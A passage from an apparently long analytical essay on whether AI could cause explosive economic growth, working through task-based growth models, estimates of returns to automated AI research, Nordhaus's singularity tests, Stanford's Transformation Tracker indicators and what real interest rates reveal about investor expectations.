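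The fast path begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.7%, and growth passes 7% in 2030, but US income per person has grown far more slowly than that in the 2020s. If the whole economy does start to behave like the computer industry, it will do so later than the simulation assumes, and the dates that follow should be later too. The fast path is therefore useful for seeing how long weak links can delay a growth explosion, but less useful for predicting when one would happen.

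Both simulations have three versions: machines eventually do every task, humans keep 3% of tasks forever, or, in the baseline, the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. On the slower path, growth is indistinguishable across the three versions for the next 75 years. Whether some tasks will always need a person therefore makes no visible difference to growth this century unless automation speeds up a lot.

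The speed of automation and the elasticity matter much more. Jones and Tonetti summarize their model with a number $\Phi$, which measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself (partly through the automation of research). Above 1, growth eventually explodes. They give an approximation for it:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{\text{human improvement} + \dfrac{\text{automation rate}}{1-\sigma}}{\text{initial growth of output}}$$

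With human improvement of 0.5%, an automation rate of 1.7%, an elasticity of 0.3 and growth of 3%, $\Phi$ is just under 1. The paper's exact figure is 0.95, and at that value growth rises toward 19% a year over a very long time instead of exploding. With the other numbers unchanged, an elasticity of 0.5 raises $\Phi$ to 1.3 and growth explodes, while an elasticity of 0.2 lowers it to about 0.88 and growth levels off near 7%. With the elasticity at 0.3, raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 1.8% would also push $\Phi$ just over 1. So a model that people often cite against explosive growth is almost exactly at the threshold for it, although an explosion near the threshold would still take a very long time to arrive.

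### Acemoglu's low estimate

Acemoglu's 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, gets its small number by multiplying a few shares together.

1. About 20% of the work done in the US economy, weighted by pay, consists of tasks that AI could affect.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all work.
3. AI saves 27% of labor costs on each of these tasks. Labor is a little over half of total costs, so the total saving is about 14%.
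4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

He then lowers the total to about 0.53% because the tasks AI takes on later will be harder than those in the early experiments.

Progress since 2024 has weakened the first three inputs. The 20% came from judgments about what language models could do around the time of GPT-4. METR, a research organization, rates AI systems by the length of the software tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. In its January 2026 figures, that length was under four minutes for GPT-4 and several hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, in which a firm had to pay for a system built for one purpose. A general model that firms rent by the word has very different costs. The 27% came from experiments in which people worked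 with an early AI assistant, so it doesn't apply to a system that does the whole task alone.

Suppose that AI can affect 40% of work, that firms find it profitable to use for 80% of that, and that it saves 60% of labor costs. These figures are generous guesses. Productivity would then rise by about 10% over ten years, or one percentage point a year, which would be a large boost but far short of explosive growth.

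Multiplying shares by savings limits how large a gain the method can produce, whatever the inputs. If AI did all human work for free, the result would be a gain of a little over 50%. The method works for the small changes that Acemoglu expected over ten years, but not for an economy in which machines replace workers altogether.

### Coey, GATE and the robots

Coey criticized the January version of Jones and Tonetti's paper in March 2026. He complains that nothing about the model is particularly "AI" and that a growth economist would have recognized all of its parts ten years ago.

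His best objection concerns directed innovation. In the model, research produces one general stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task in fixed proportions, but real companies choose what to work on. If a single human task were holding back a large part of the economy, anyone who automated it would make a fortune, so many engineers would work on it. The last weak links might then be automated much sooner than in the simulations.

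This objection is correct but incomplete. Firms have always had good reasons to automate their most expensive tasks, and the historical automation rate of only about 2% a year already includes those efforts. Self-driving cars, which Jones mentions, have been slow to arrive despite an obvious and enormous market. More than 20 years have passed since the DARPA race of 2005. The objection changes the forecast only if AI makes engineers better at removing bottlenecks than they used to be, and pre-2023 data can't settle whether it does.

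Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that firms can accumulate by investing in AI. This matters less than it seems to, because a machine that does a person's task in Jones and Tonetti's model is already a perfect substitute for the person, so a digital worker is just another form of capital. The number of remaining human tasks that digital workers can do, and how quickly their cost falls, would matter more. If they can do only cognitive work, physical work becomes the weak link. If they also have robot bodies, the model becomes the version with full automation, which arrives sooner.

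He argues more generally that parameters estimated from the past 40 years may not stay fixed when AI changes how people do research and production. He concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. Nobody has yet shown how much faster the economy in Jones and Tonetti's model would grow with his changes.

Epoch AI's GATE simulation (2025) starts from computing power instead of the historical pace of automation. Investment funds chips and AI research, more computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. Epoch AI found that large accelerations in growth came more easily than it had expected. This is some evidence for fast growth, since people trying to build a sensible model usually don't want it to produce runaway growth, but the result follows largely from the assumption that enough computing power automates any task.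 GATE differs from Jones and Tonetti's model more in the assumed pace of automation than in the economics. Jones and Tonetti get slow growth because they take that pace from the past, while GATE gets fast growth because it derives the pace from growth in computing power.

Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. He expects general-purpose robots to work as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, while he reads Jones's slower simulation as putting this in the 2040s or later. He thinks this difference in timing explains nearly all of their disagreement.

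He overstates the part about elasticity. Something will always be scarce, and he himself expects energy to be a limit. Conversable Economist adds land, natural resources and the time organizations take to change. How much the scarce input limits output still depends on $\sigma$, but how fast that input can grow changes. People get better at their tasks by perhaps 0.5% a year, while robots can build power plants and more robots.

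Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that they expect people to keep doing for several decades, including calming a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030, AI will exceed human productivity at whichever of these tasks the economy needs in order to grow. He bases this partly on METR's measurements, which cover software, and simply claims that the pattern extends to physical work. Skeptics don't have to accept that step, but they can check his prediction about robots in 2031.

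Much of the disagreement over model structure therefore depends on two measurable quantities. The first is the share of today's income that goes to tasks machines can do more cheaply than people, which changes every year as AI improves. The second is the elasticity, for which the evidence is old, indirect and unlikely to get much better until AI has made some large group of tasks nearly free. Two modeling choices, the fixed list of tasks and the single stock of ideas, matter mainly because they affect how fast machines take over tasks.

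### Trying other values

A reader can test a forecast by solving the formula for the share of the economy that AI would have to make free. Ten years of 30% growth would make the economy nearly fourteen times as large, and the table shows what share of today's income the free tasks must earn to produce that rise. One column assumes that the inputs now used in those tasks stay idle, and the other assumes that they all move to the remaining tasks and work equally well there.

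| Elasticity | Share needed if inputs stay idle | Share needed if inputs move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.997% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 99.8% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 41% |

The calculation ignores ordinary growth and new investment, so the true thresholds are somewhat lower. It also assumes the tasks become free, which makes the thresholds too low for tasks that only become cheap.

The forecast that AI will do all remote work by 2030 and set off explosive growth fails at every elasticity in the table if remote work earns a third of income. With an elasticity of 0.3, the total gain from free remote work equals less than one year of 30% growth if the displaced workers stay idle, and about a year and a half if they find other work. Even at 0.8, the gain equals six to eight years of such growth.

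A forecast that robots will also take over most physical work is much harder to dismiss. If the tasks that AI and robots make free account for 90% of today's income, and inputs can move between tasks, the forecast passes at all four elasticities. The forecaster then has to justify the 90% figure and the date by which machines will reach it.

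## Testing whether automated research would speed itself up

A forecaster who expects machines to take over most work within a few years can argue that the past pace of automation no longer applies, because AI will do the research that produces better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good made an early version of this argument in 1965, writing that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Economists have since put the argument into an equation, in which the explosion depends on whether better AI adds research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find.

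### The idea-production equation

The standard equation comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is research effort and $\delta$ is a constant. The parameter $\lambda$ describes how well researchers work in parallel. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and below 1 they partly duplicate one another's work. The parameter $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate of technology:

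$$g = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as technology improves, so research effort has to keep rising to keep growth steady. Technology then grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as effort. This ratio, $r$, is called the returns to research. It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that $A$ measures how much research those computers can do. Doubling $A$ doubles the research workforce, so $L$ is proportional to $A$ and the growth rate becomes

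$$g = c A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, which means returns to research above 1. At exactly 1 the pace never changes, and below 1 it fades. The difference $\lambda-\beta$ does the same job as the growth exponent in Roodman's curve, so with returns above 1 this model also reaches infinity at a finite date.

Full automation would also suddenly increase the number of researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. Such companies now employ thousands. The increase would speed up research once, but whether research then kept getting faster would depend on $r$.

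### One case above 1 and one below

Chan and colleagues consider a case with $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so returns are about 1.4. They start from an estimate that better software currently doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months, and leave out the jump in the number of researchers. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. For a case with returns below 1, the table uses $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.83$, close to an estimate for chess software.

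| | Returns of 1.4 | Returns of 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Each later doubling, compared with the one before | 24% shorter | 13% longer |
| Time for nine doublings (a 512-fold improvement) | 17 months | 5 years 8 months |
| Pace at the end, compared with the start | 11 times faster | about a third as fast |

In the faster case, progress reaches ten times today's pace by the end, so a year's worth takes about five weeks. But the same equation reaches infinity after 19 months, so the model must fail by then, and the predicted tenfold speedup comes less than two months earlier.

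The slower case shouldn't reassure a skeptic much either. Progress slows over time, but AI research still becomes 512 times as efficient in under six years. Progress can therefore be very rapid even when returns are below 1, which is too low for a self-sustaining acceleration.

### How quickly research gets harder

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, is the best-known evidence on diminishing returns. It found that the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep income per person growing steadily. Research effort must therefore grow by more than 5% a year to sustain income growth of about 2%, so returns to research across the economy are a little under 0.4.

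"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also found that keeping chip density doubling every two years took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density grew about 35% a year, while an 18-fold rise in researchers over some 45 years is only about 6.5% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second puts returns to chip research above 5. People often cite the 18-fold rise as proof that research progress fades, but ideas in a field can get much harder to find while its returns stay far above 1.

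Bloom and his colleagues measured effort by research spending, which includes equipment as well as people, so an AI that added only researchers would get lower returns. But *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* says that their evidence is inconclusive even for ordinary research. When a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs may replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement. Research on each old product would look less and less productive even if research as a whole did not.

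*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates for AI software by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
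| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and the data behind it are weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so it may account for some of the progress they credit to researchers. Some improvements, including the transformer design behind modern language models, also help much more at large scale than at small scale.

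The worked case uses a $\lambda$ of 1.40, an average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, and this high value looks like a result of this. Economists normally assume that $\lambda$ is at most 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe unless something else, such as computing power, was also growing. Lowering $\lambda$ to 1 without changing $\beta$ reduces returns to 0.99, and the acceleration disappears. Lowering both in proportion keeps returns at 1.4 and delays the tenfold speedup from 17 months to about 23.

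The estimates of returns could also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run.

### Cheaper researchers and better ones

The equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would have matched Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore divides AI research into tasks, as Jones and Tonetti do for the whole economy. He lets AI improve in both efficiency, which is how much research a given computer does on tasks that AI can already perform, and capability, which is the share of tasks that AI can perform.

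Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become the weak link. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the automated workforce doesn't grow. The two conditions are

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_C = \frac{g_\alpha}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} > 1$$

where $g_\nu$ is the growth of efficiency, $g_\alpha$ is the rate at which the share of human-only tasks shrinks, $g_R$ is the growth of research effort, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks.

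Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, which puts the efficiency returns at 1.07. To estimate the capability returns, he combines METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests. With an elasticity of 0.61, the share of tasks that need a person has to shrink by about 28% a year for the capability returns to reach 1. He estimates that software progress alone has been shrinking it by nearly 70% a year, which puts the capability returns at 3.45.

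He drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of draws. He rightly warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because different ranges would give a different share. His finding that efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of draws is firmer.

The efficiency estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, which would put the returns between 0.5 and 2.7. The main estimate he uses comes from openly available models, while the staff figures come from leading companies, most of which keep their models private. If the effort behind those efficiency gains grew only half as fast as he assumes, the returns would be 2.1. The capability estimate assumes that only a task's length makes it hard for AI.

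### Whether the loop sustains itself today

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI already improves AI research enough to keep progress accelerating with no additional researchers or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

1. the returns to research;
2. how much a more capable model raises research effort;
3. how much more efficient algorithms raise a model's capability.

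The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and calculate that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9% per point, about 60% of what the loop needs to sustain itself.

The conclusion that AI is not yet driving a self-sustaining acceleration is provisional. The 9% figure relies on reported gains for AI engineers, and Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the true figure has been rising. If it keeps rising, the loop could pass the threshold before AI has automated all research.

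A high degree of automation doesn't show that the threshold has been passed. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026. Research productivity could still have risen only modestly if writing code was never what held researchers up. Two of the economists behind the 9% estimate also complain, in a post published by METR (2026), that people define "recursive self-improvement" very differently. A skeptic should ask whether a company is claiming automation, faster progress, or progress that would keep accelerating without more computers.

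These papers are less independent than they look. Whitfill helped produce both the language-model estimate and the 9% figure, and Davidson and Korinek are among Chan's co-authors. The papers agree partly because they share data and equations.

### Experiments and training runs take computers and time

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, which need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing on the final training of models and most of the rest on experiments. A million automated researchers with good ideas would still have to share the same machines to test them.

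How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. By another estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model. Under the formula for free tasks, an unlimited supply of free researchers would then raise research output by half if the elasticity were 0.5, or multiply it by about five if the elasticity were 0.8. If the elasticity were above 1, output could rise without limit. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from changes in relative prices, and their results ranged from almost no substitution to easy substitution.

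The answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, Chan and colleagues say, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest models in the same proportion. If researchers can learn what works from small tests, the need for experiments would limit progress much less. Researchers already make some predictions from small tests, and better AI might improve the method.

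Training time is a separate constraint, because large runs can last three months or more. In the case with returns of 1.4, the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth takes 16 days. To keep to that schedule, developers would have to get several doublings from each new model or improve existing models without retraining them.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time per cycle of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly toward zero. If each cycle takes at least some fixed amount of time, that can't happen, however large each improvement is. Growth could still be faster than exponential, so this objection weakens the most extreme forecasts and their dates more than it weakens the case for rapid progress.

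### From faster AI research to faster growth

Even if AI research accelerated, economic growth might not. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that raise output. Computers can quickly check whether a new algorithm saves time, so AI may learn to write algorithms much sooner than it learns to run a clinical trial. The acceleration could also stall within AI research. If training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, reducing one process's share to zero only doubles overall efficiency, and any further gains must come from improving the other.

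*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a skeptical essay, calls such bottlenecks structural and argues that faster model development doesn't remove them. Companies still need permission to deploy their systems, customers have to adopt them, new medicines need trials, and new factories need builders.

More research output may not mean proportionally more progress. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of papers published since 1980 in which natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5%. The scientists who adopted AI may have been more productive anyway. In the paper's own model, heavy use of AI can lead firms to choose safer projects, because competitors will soon overtake any invention.

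At the economy-wide returns of a little under 0.4, if AI permanently raised all US research effort tenfold, income per person would eventually be about 2.4 times what it would otherwise have been. Matching the nearly fourteenfold rise from ten years of 30% growth would take roughly a thousand times as much research.

Supporters answer that this treats research as the only thing that changes. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two further kinds of feedback: advances in one field help research in others, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.6% and chip progress by 0.5%, and that a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip progress by 0.6% and software progress by 0.5%. Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, but when both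 improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, so together they can.

In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other fields leads to infinite growth within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. That reply is sound, but the dispute then becomes how fast machines would take over those tasks.

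In task-based models with a fixed number of people, sustaining a given growth rate of output requires the share of human-only tasks to shrink at about $(1-\sigma)$ times that rate, where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, 30% growth requires machines to take over about 17% of the remaining human tasks every year. By ChatGPT's count, machines have taken over 1.7% of the remaining tasks in US businesses each year since 1950.

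Automation appears to be moving much faster than its historical rate in AI research. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI did 1% of the company's research and development largely on its own in March 2026, and 26% in August. The remaining share fell from 99% to 74% in five months, a pace that would halve it in a year. Anthropic rated its own work, and the period is short. Still, the figures show that automation at ten times the historical rate is possible in at least one field. Explosive growth would require a similar pace in construction, health care and manufacturing as well.

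### Measurements that would narrow the range

The most useful experiment of the kind Ho and Whitfill call for in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* would vary researchers and computing power separately. A company could randomly give similar teams twice the staff, twice the computing power, both or neither, and then compare how much each team reduced the cost of reaching a fixed test score. If extra staff helped only when computing power also rose, millions of automated researchers would add little without more computing power. If extra staff helped just as much without it, the main argument against a software-driven explosion would be much weaker. Such a trial would be expensive, and results from small teams might not hold for millions of AI researchers.

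Better data on efficiency would help almost as much. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs together. AI companies could supply much of this data by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model since 2024 and what it costs to reach the same score with each new model.

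Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. No public data exist on spending to run AI researchers. The share of technical advances that AI produces would be more informative than the share of code it writes. Anthropic has sorted its research work into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each. It publishes only the totals, but the full list would show whether the tasks people still do are being automated as quickly as the easy ones were.

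## Which economic statistics would show a transformation

If machines were starting to replace workers throughout the economy, some official statistics should change before growth reached 30% a year. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed six tests of whether this is happening. The results below come from a 2017 draft of the paper, which uses US data up to about 2015. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near", where "singularity" means growth above 20% a year.

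### Nordhaus's six tests

In Nordhaus's model, firms produce output with workers and information capital, meaning computers and software. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily this capital can replace labor and is different from the elasticity between tasks. If it is above 1, cheaper computers take a rising share of income. The economy then relies more and more on an input it can produce, and growth speeds up even though technology improves at a constant rate. In his example, with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and computers that improve by 10% a year, growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. If the elasticity is below 1, the computers' share shrinks and output per person eventually stops growing.

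| Test | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labor (elasticity above 1) | Otherwise the supply of workers limits output | Ambiguous: the elasticity is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth rises | Output grows ever faster than the workforce | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital share rises | Machines do more of the work, so their owners get more of the income | Positive, but about a century away |
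| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Improving computers pile up faster than output grows | Negative: the ratio fell slowly |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Firms buy more of the capital that improves fastest | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Unmeasured productivity growth rises | Official figures might miss the acceleration | Negative: industries outside computing show no broad speedup |

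Nordhaus's estimate of a century comes from a simulation in which growth passes 20% a year at about the time the capital share passes 80%. The actual share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, which would take it to 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. More recent data barely change this date. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives labor's share of US business output as 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share going to everything else is therefore 47%, and at the rate Nordhaus used, it would take 70 years to reach 80%.

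Extending a straight line is a poor way to look for an acceleration. Doing so with English output in 1700 would have missed the Industrial Revolution. The capital share is also a rough measure, because Nordhaus counts all income other than workers' pay, including depreciation and the earnings of the self-employed.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, rightly treats the failed predictions as evidence against the model that made them. On the evidence available by 2015, these failures count against the idea that cheaper computers alone will gradually displace labor. They count much less against task-based models, in which growth can accelerate even with a low elasticity of substitution if machines keep taking over new tasks.

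Nordhaus also checked whether consumers had shifted their spending toward the products that were getting cheaper fastest, which would raise measured growth. Across 89 categories of US spending since 1929, they had shifted slightly away from those products, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

### The Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Brynjolfsson and Trammell work, now runs a monthly successor to these tests called the Transformation Tracker. According to the Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, the tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's six tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It drops the elasticity because nobody can estimate it promptly and consistently, and unmeasured productivity for a similar reason, but the Lab plans to add an indicator based on GDP-B.

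The third test it drops is the ratio of capital to output, because that ratio could move in either direction. Suppose a country's capital is worth three years of its output. For that capital to grow 30% a year, the country would have to invest 90% of its output in new capital, on top of replacing what wears out. If it can spare only a third of its output, its capital can grow that fast only when it is worth about 1.1 years of output, which means each machine produces nearly three times as much as before. The ratio might therefore rise while firms build machines that don't yet add much output, then fall once growth speeds up.

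The Lab adds output growth, labor productivity, real interest rates, energy use and the network-adjusted capital share. The last is the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital anywhere in its supply chain. Suppose a firm sells a circuit board for $100. It pays its workers $20, keeps $30 for its owners and spends $50 on chips. The chip maker pays its workers $15 and keeps $35 for its owners. Owners receive $65 in total, so the share is 65%. A share of 100% would mean that no stage of production, including making the machines, used paid human work.

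The 12 indicators had these grades on July 1, 2026:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and R&D as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labor productivity growth; network-adjusted capital share in electronics; highest network-adjusted share in any industry; energy consumption |
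| Contradictory | None |

The Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Output growth and both kinds of productivity growth, the indicators closest to what the growth models predict, are neutral. The Lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends.

Those older trends earn a strong grade because of how the Lab calculates the grades.

1. It fits a straight-line trend, plus random ups and downs that fade over time, to each indicator's history up to 2019. Most of the series start in 1997.
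2. It simulates many possible values for the years after 2019, with the trend frozen at its 2010 level.
3. It compares the indicator's average over the latest year with the simulated values. An average at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence, and one between the 80th and the 95th is mild. An average at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory.

Because the trend stops in 2010, an indicator that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually count as strong evidence. Suppose a share was rising by half a percentage point a year and its random variation has a standard deviation of two points. The 95th percentile is then about 3.3 points above the 2010 level, which the old trend alone would reach by 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released.

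The Lab chose this baseline because it regards the persistence of a trend as evidence. That is reasonable if automation has been transforming the economy gradually for decades, which is roughly how Jones and Tonetti explain past US growth. The baseline is less useful for judging whether AI has changed anything since 2022. To judge that, the Lab would also have to grade each indicator against its old trend extended to the present. Based on the Lab's own description, the capital share would then probably lose its strong grade.

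### How often twelve indicators give a false alarm

Even if nothing unusual is happening, each indicator has a 5% chance of reaching the 95th percentile. With 12 independent indicators, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

Even without a transformation, the chance that at least one indicator would show strong evidence is therefore just under 50%, and the chance that two or more would is about 12%. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the Lab would have to raise the threshold for strong evidence to about the 99.6th percentile.

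The indicators aren't independent, however. Output growth and labor productivity growth usually rise together, as do energy consumption and electricity generation. If all 12 always moved together, the chance of at least one false alarm would be only 5%, but any false alarm would appear in all 12. If they instead formed six pairs, and the two indicators in each pair always moved together, the chance of at least one strong grade would fall from 46% to 26%. But strong grades would come in pairs, so the chance of at least two would rise from 12% to 26%. Correlation therefore makes a false alarm less likely, but it also makes several strong grades weaker evidence than they would be if the indicators were independent.

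Checking every year adds to the problem. If each year's results were independent, the chance of at least one strong grade within five years would be about 95%. The true figure is lower because the indicators change slowly.

The July grades look unusual by this standard. Six of the 12 indicators were at or above the 80th percentile, where chance would put two or three. If the indicators were independent, six or more would score that high only 2% of the time. None was graded contradictory, though chance would also produce two or three of those. Correlation between the indicators makes such a result more likely, but the frozen trend probably matters more, since it favors high grades for any indicator that was already rising before 2019. The July grades are therefore good evidence that the US economy uses more software and pays a smaller share of its income to workers than in 2010, which few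 skeptics would dispute.

### What interest rates reveal

Most of the indicators describe what the economy has already done. Interest rates also depend on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that anyone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now and a good reason to borrow. If enough people expect this, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) has to rise until somebody is willing to lend. The simplest version is the Ramsey rule:

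$$r = \rho + \eta g$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ measures impatience, $g$ is the growth of consumption per person, and $\eta$ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. With $\rho$ at 1% and $\eta$ at 1, growth of 1% implies a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies a rate of 31%. A serious risk of human extinction would also raise rates, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money. High rates could therefore mean that investors expect either rapid growth or a serious risk of extinction.

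Chow and colleagues support the theory with data on inflation-linked bonds, which pay a fixed return on top of inflation. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They also find that rates are higher when professional forecasters expect faster growth, based on surveys covering 89 countries. But inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades, so the 20-year periods overlap heavily, and no country in the data came close to 30% growth.

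Some skeptics have cited low real interest rates as evidence against early dates for advanced AI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) notes that the 30-year real rate was only 1.6% in May 2023. In their original blog post, Chow and colleagues concluded from similarly low rates that either transformative AI was probably decades away or financial markets were badly wrong.

A low real interest rate is strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth soon, but weak evidence that they have dismissed it. If investors were certain that 30% growth would begin in five years, then by the Ramsey rule the ten-year real rate should be 16.5%, the average of five years at 2% and five at 31%. A bond that pays $1 after ten years would cost 19 cents, compared with 82 cents if growth stayed at 1%. If investors saw only a one-in-ten chance of the explosion, the bond's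 price would be a weighted average of the two, about 76 cents, which corresponds to a rate of just 2.8%. Even odds would give a rate of 6.8%.

Growth could also accelerate without raising interest rates. If AI makes the future more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution. If it keeps producing new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may be worth as much to them when they are richer as it is now. The same could happen if people care mainly about being richer than their neighbors.

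Interest rates also depend on who benefits from the growth, and the economist Caleb Maresca has built two reasonable models in which AI moves them in opposite directions. In one, whose abstract Marginal Revolution reproduces in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls almost to zero. In an earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates could rise to between 10% and 16% before the technology arrives. A household's share of the future AI workforce depends on its wealth in that model, so households compete to get rich first, and lenders demand a high return for giving up money in the meantime.

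Nordhaus expected real interest rates to fall to zero as growth accelerated. This is hard to reconcile with his own model, in which each unit of capital produces more and more, so its return should rise.

Bond market evidence complicates the test further. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should have risen if investors took each advance as a sign of faster growth. Instead they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

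Andrews and Farboodi compared bonds of many maturities over several time windows, so they faced the same multiple-testing problem as the tracker. They corrected for the number of maturities. For those 17 releases, the probability of a result this strong by chance is 0.7% with one method and a short window, and 12% with the least favorable combination of method and window. The pattern is probably real.

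In the simplest model, the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. If those effects lasted, 30 releases would have lowered it by 1.5 points, which is hard to believe, so Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations. AI profits may go to wealthy people who save most of what they earn, or faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They can't tell which explanation is right, and until someone can, a rise or fall in rates alone isn't good evidence about growth.

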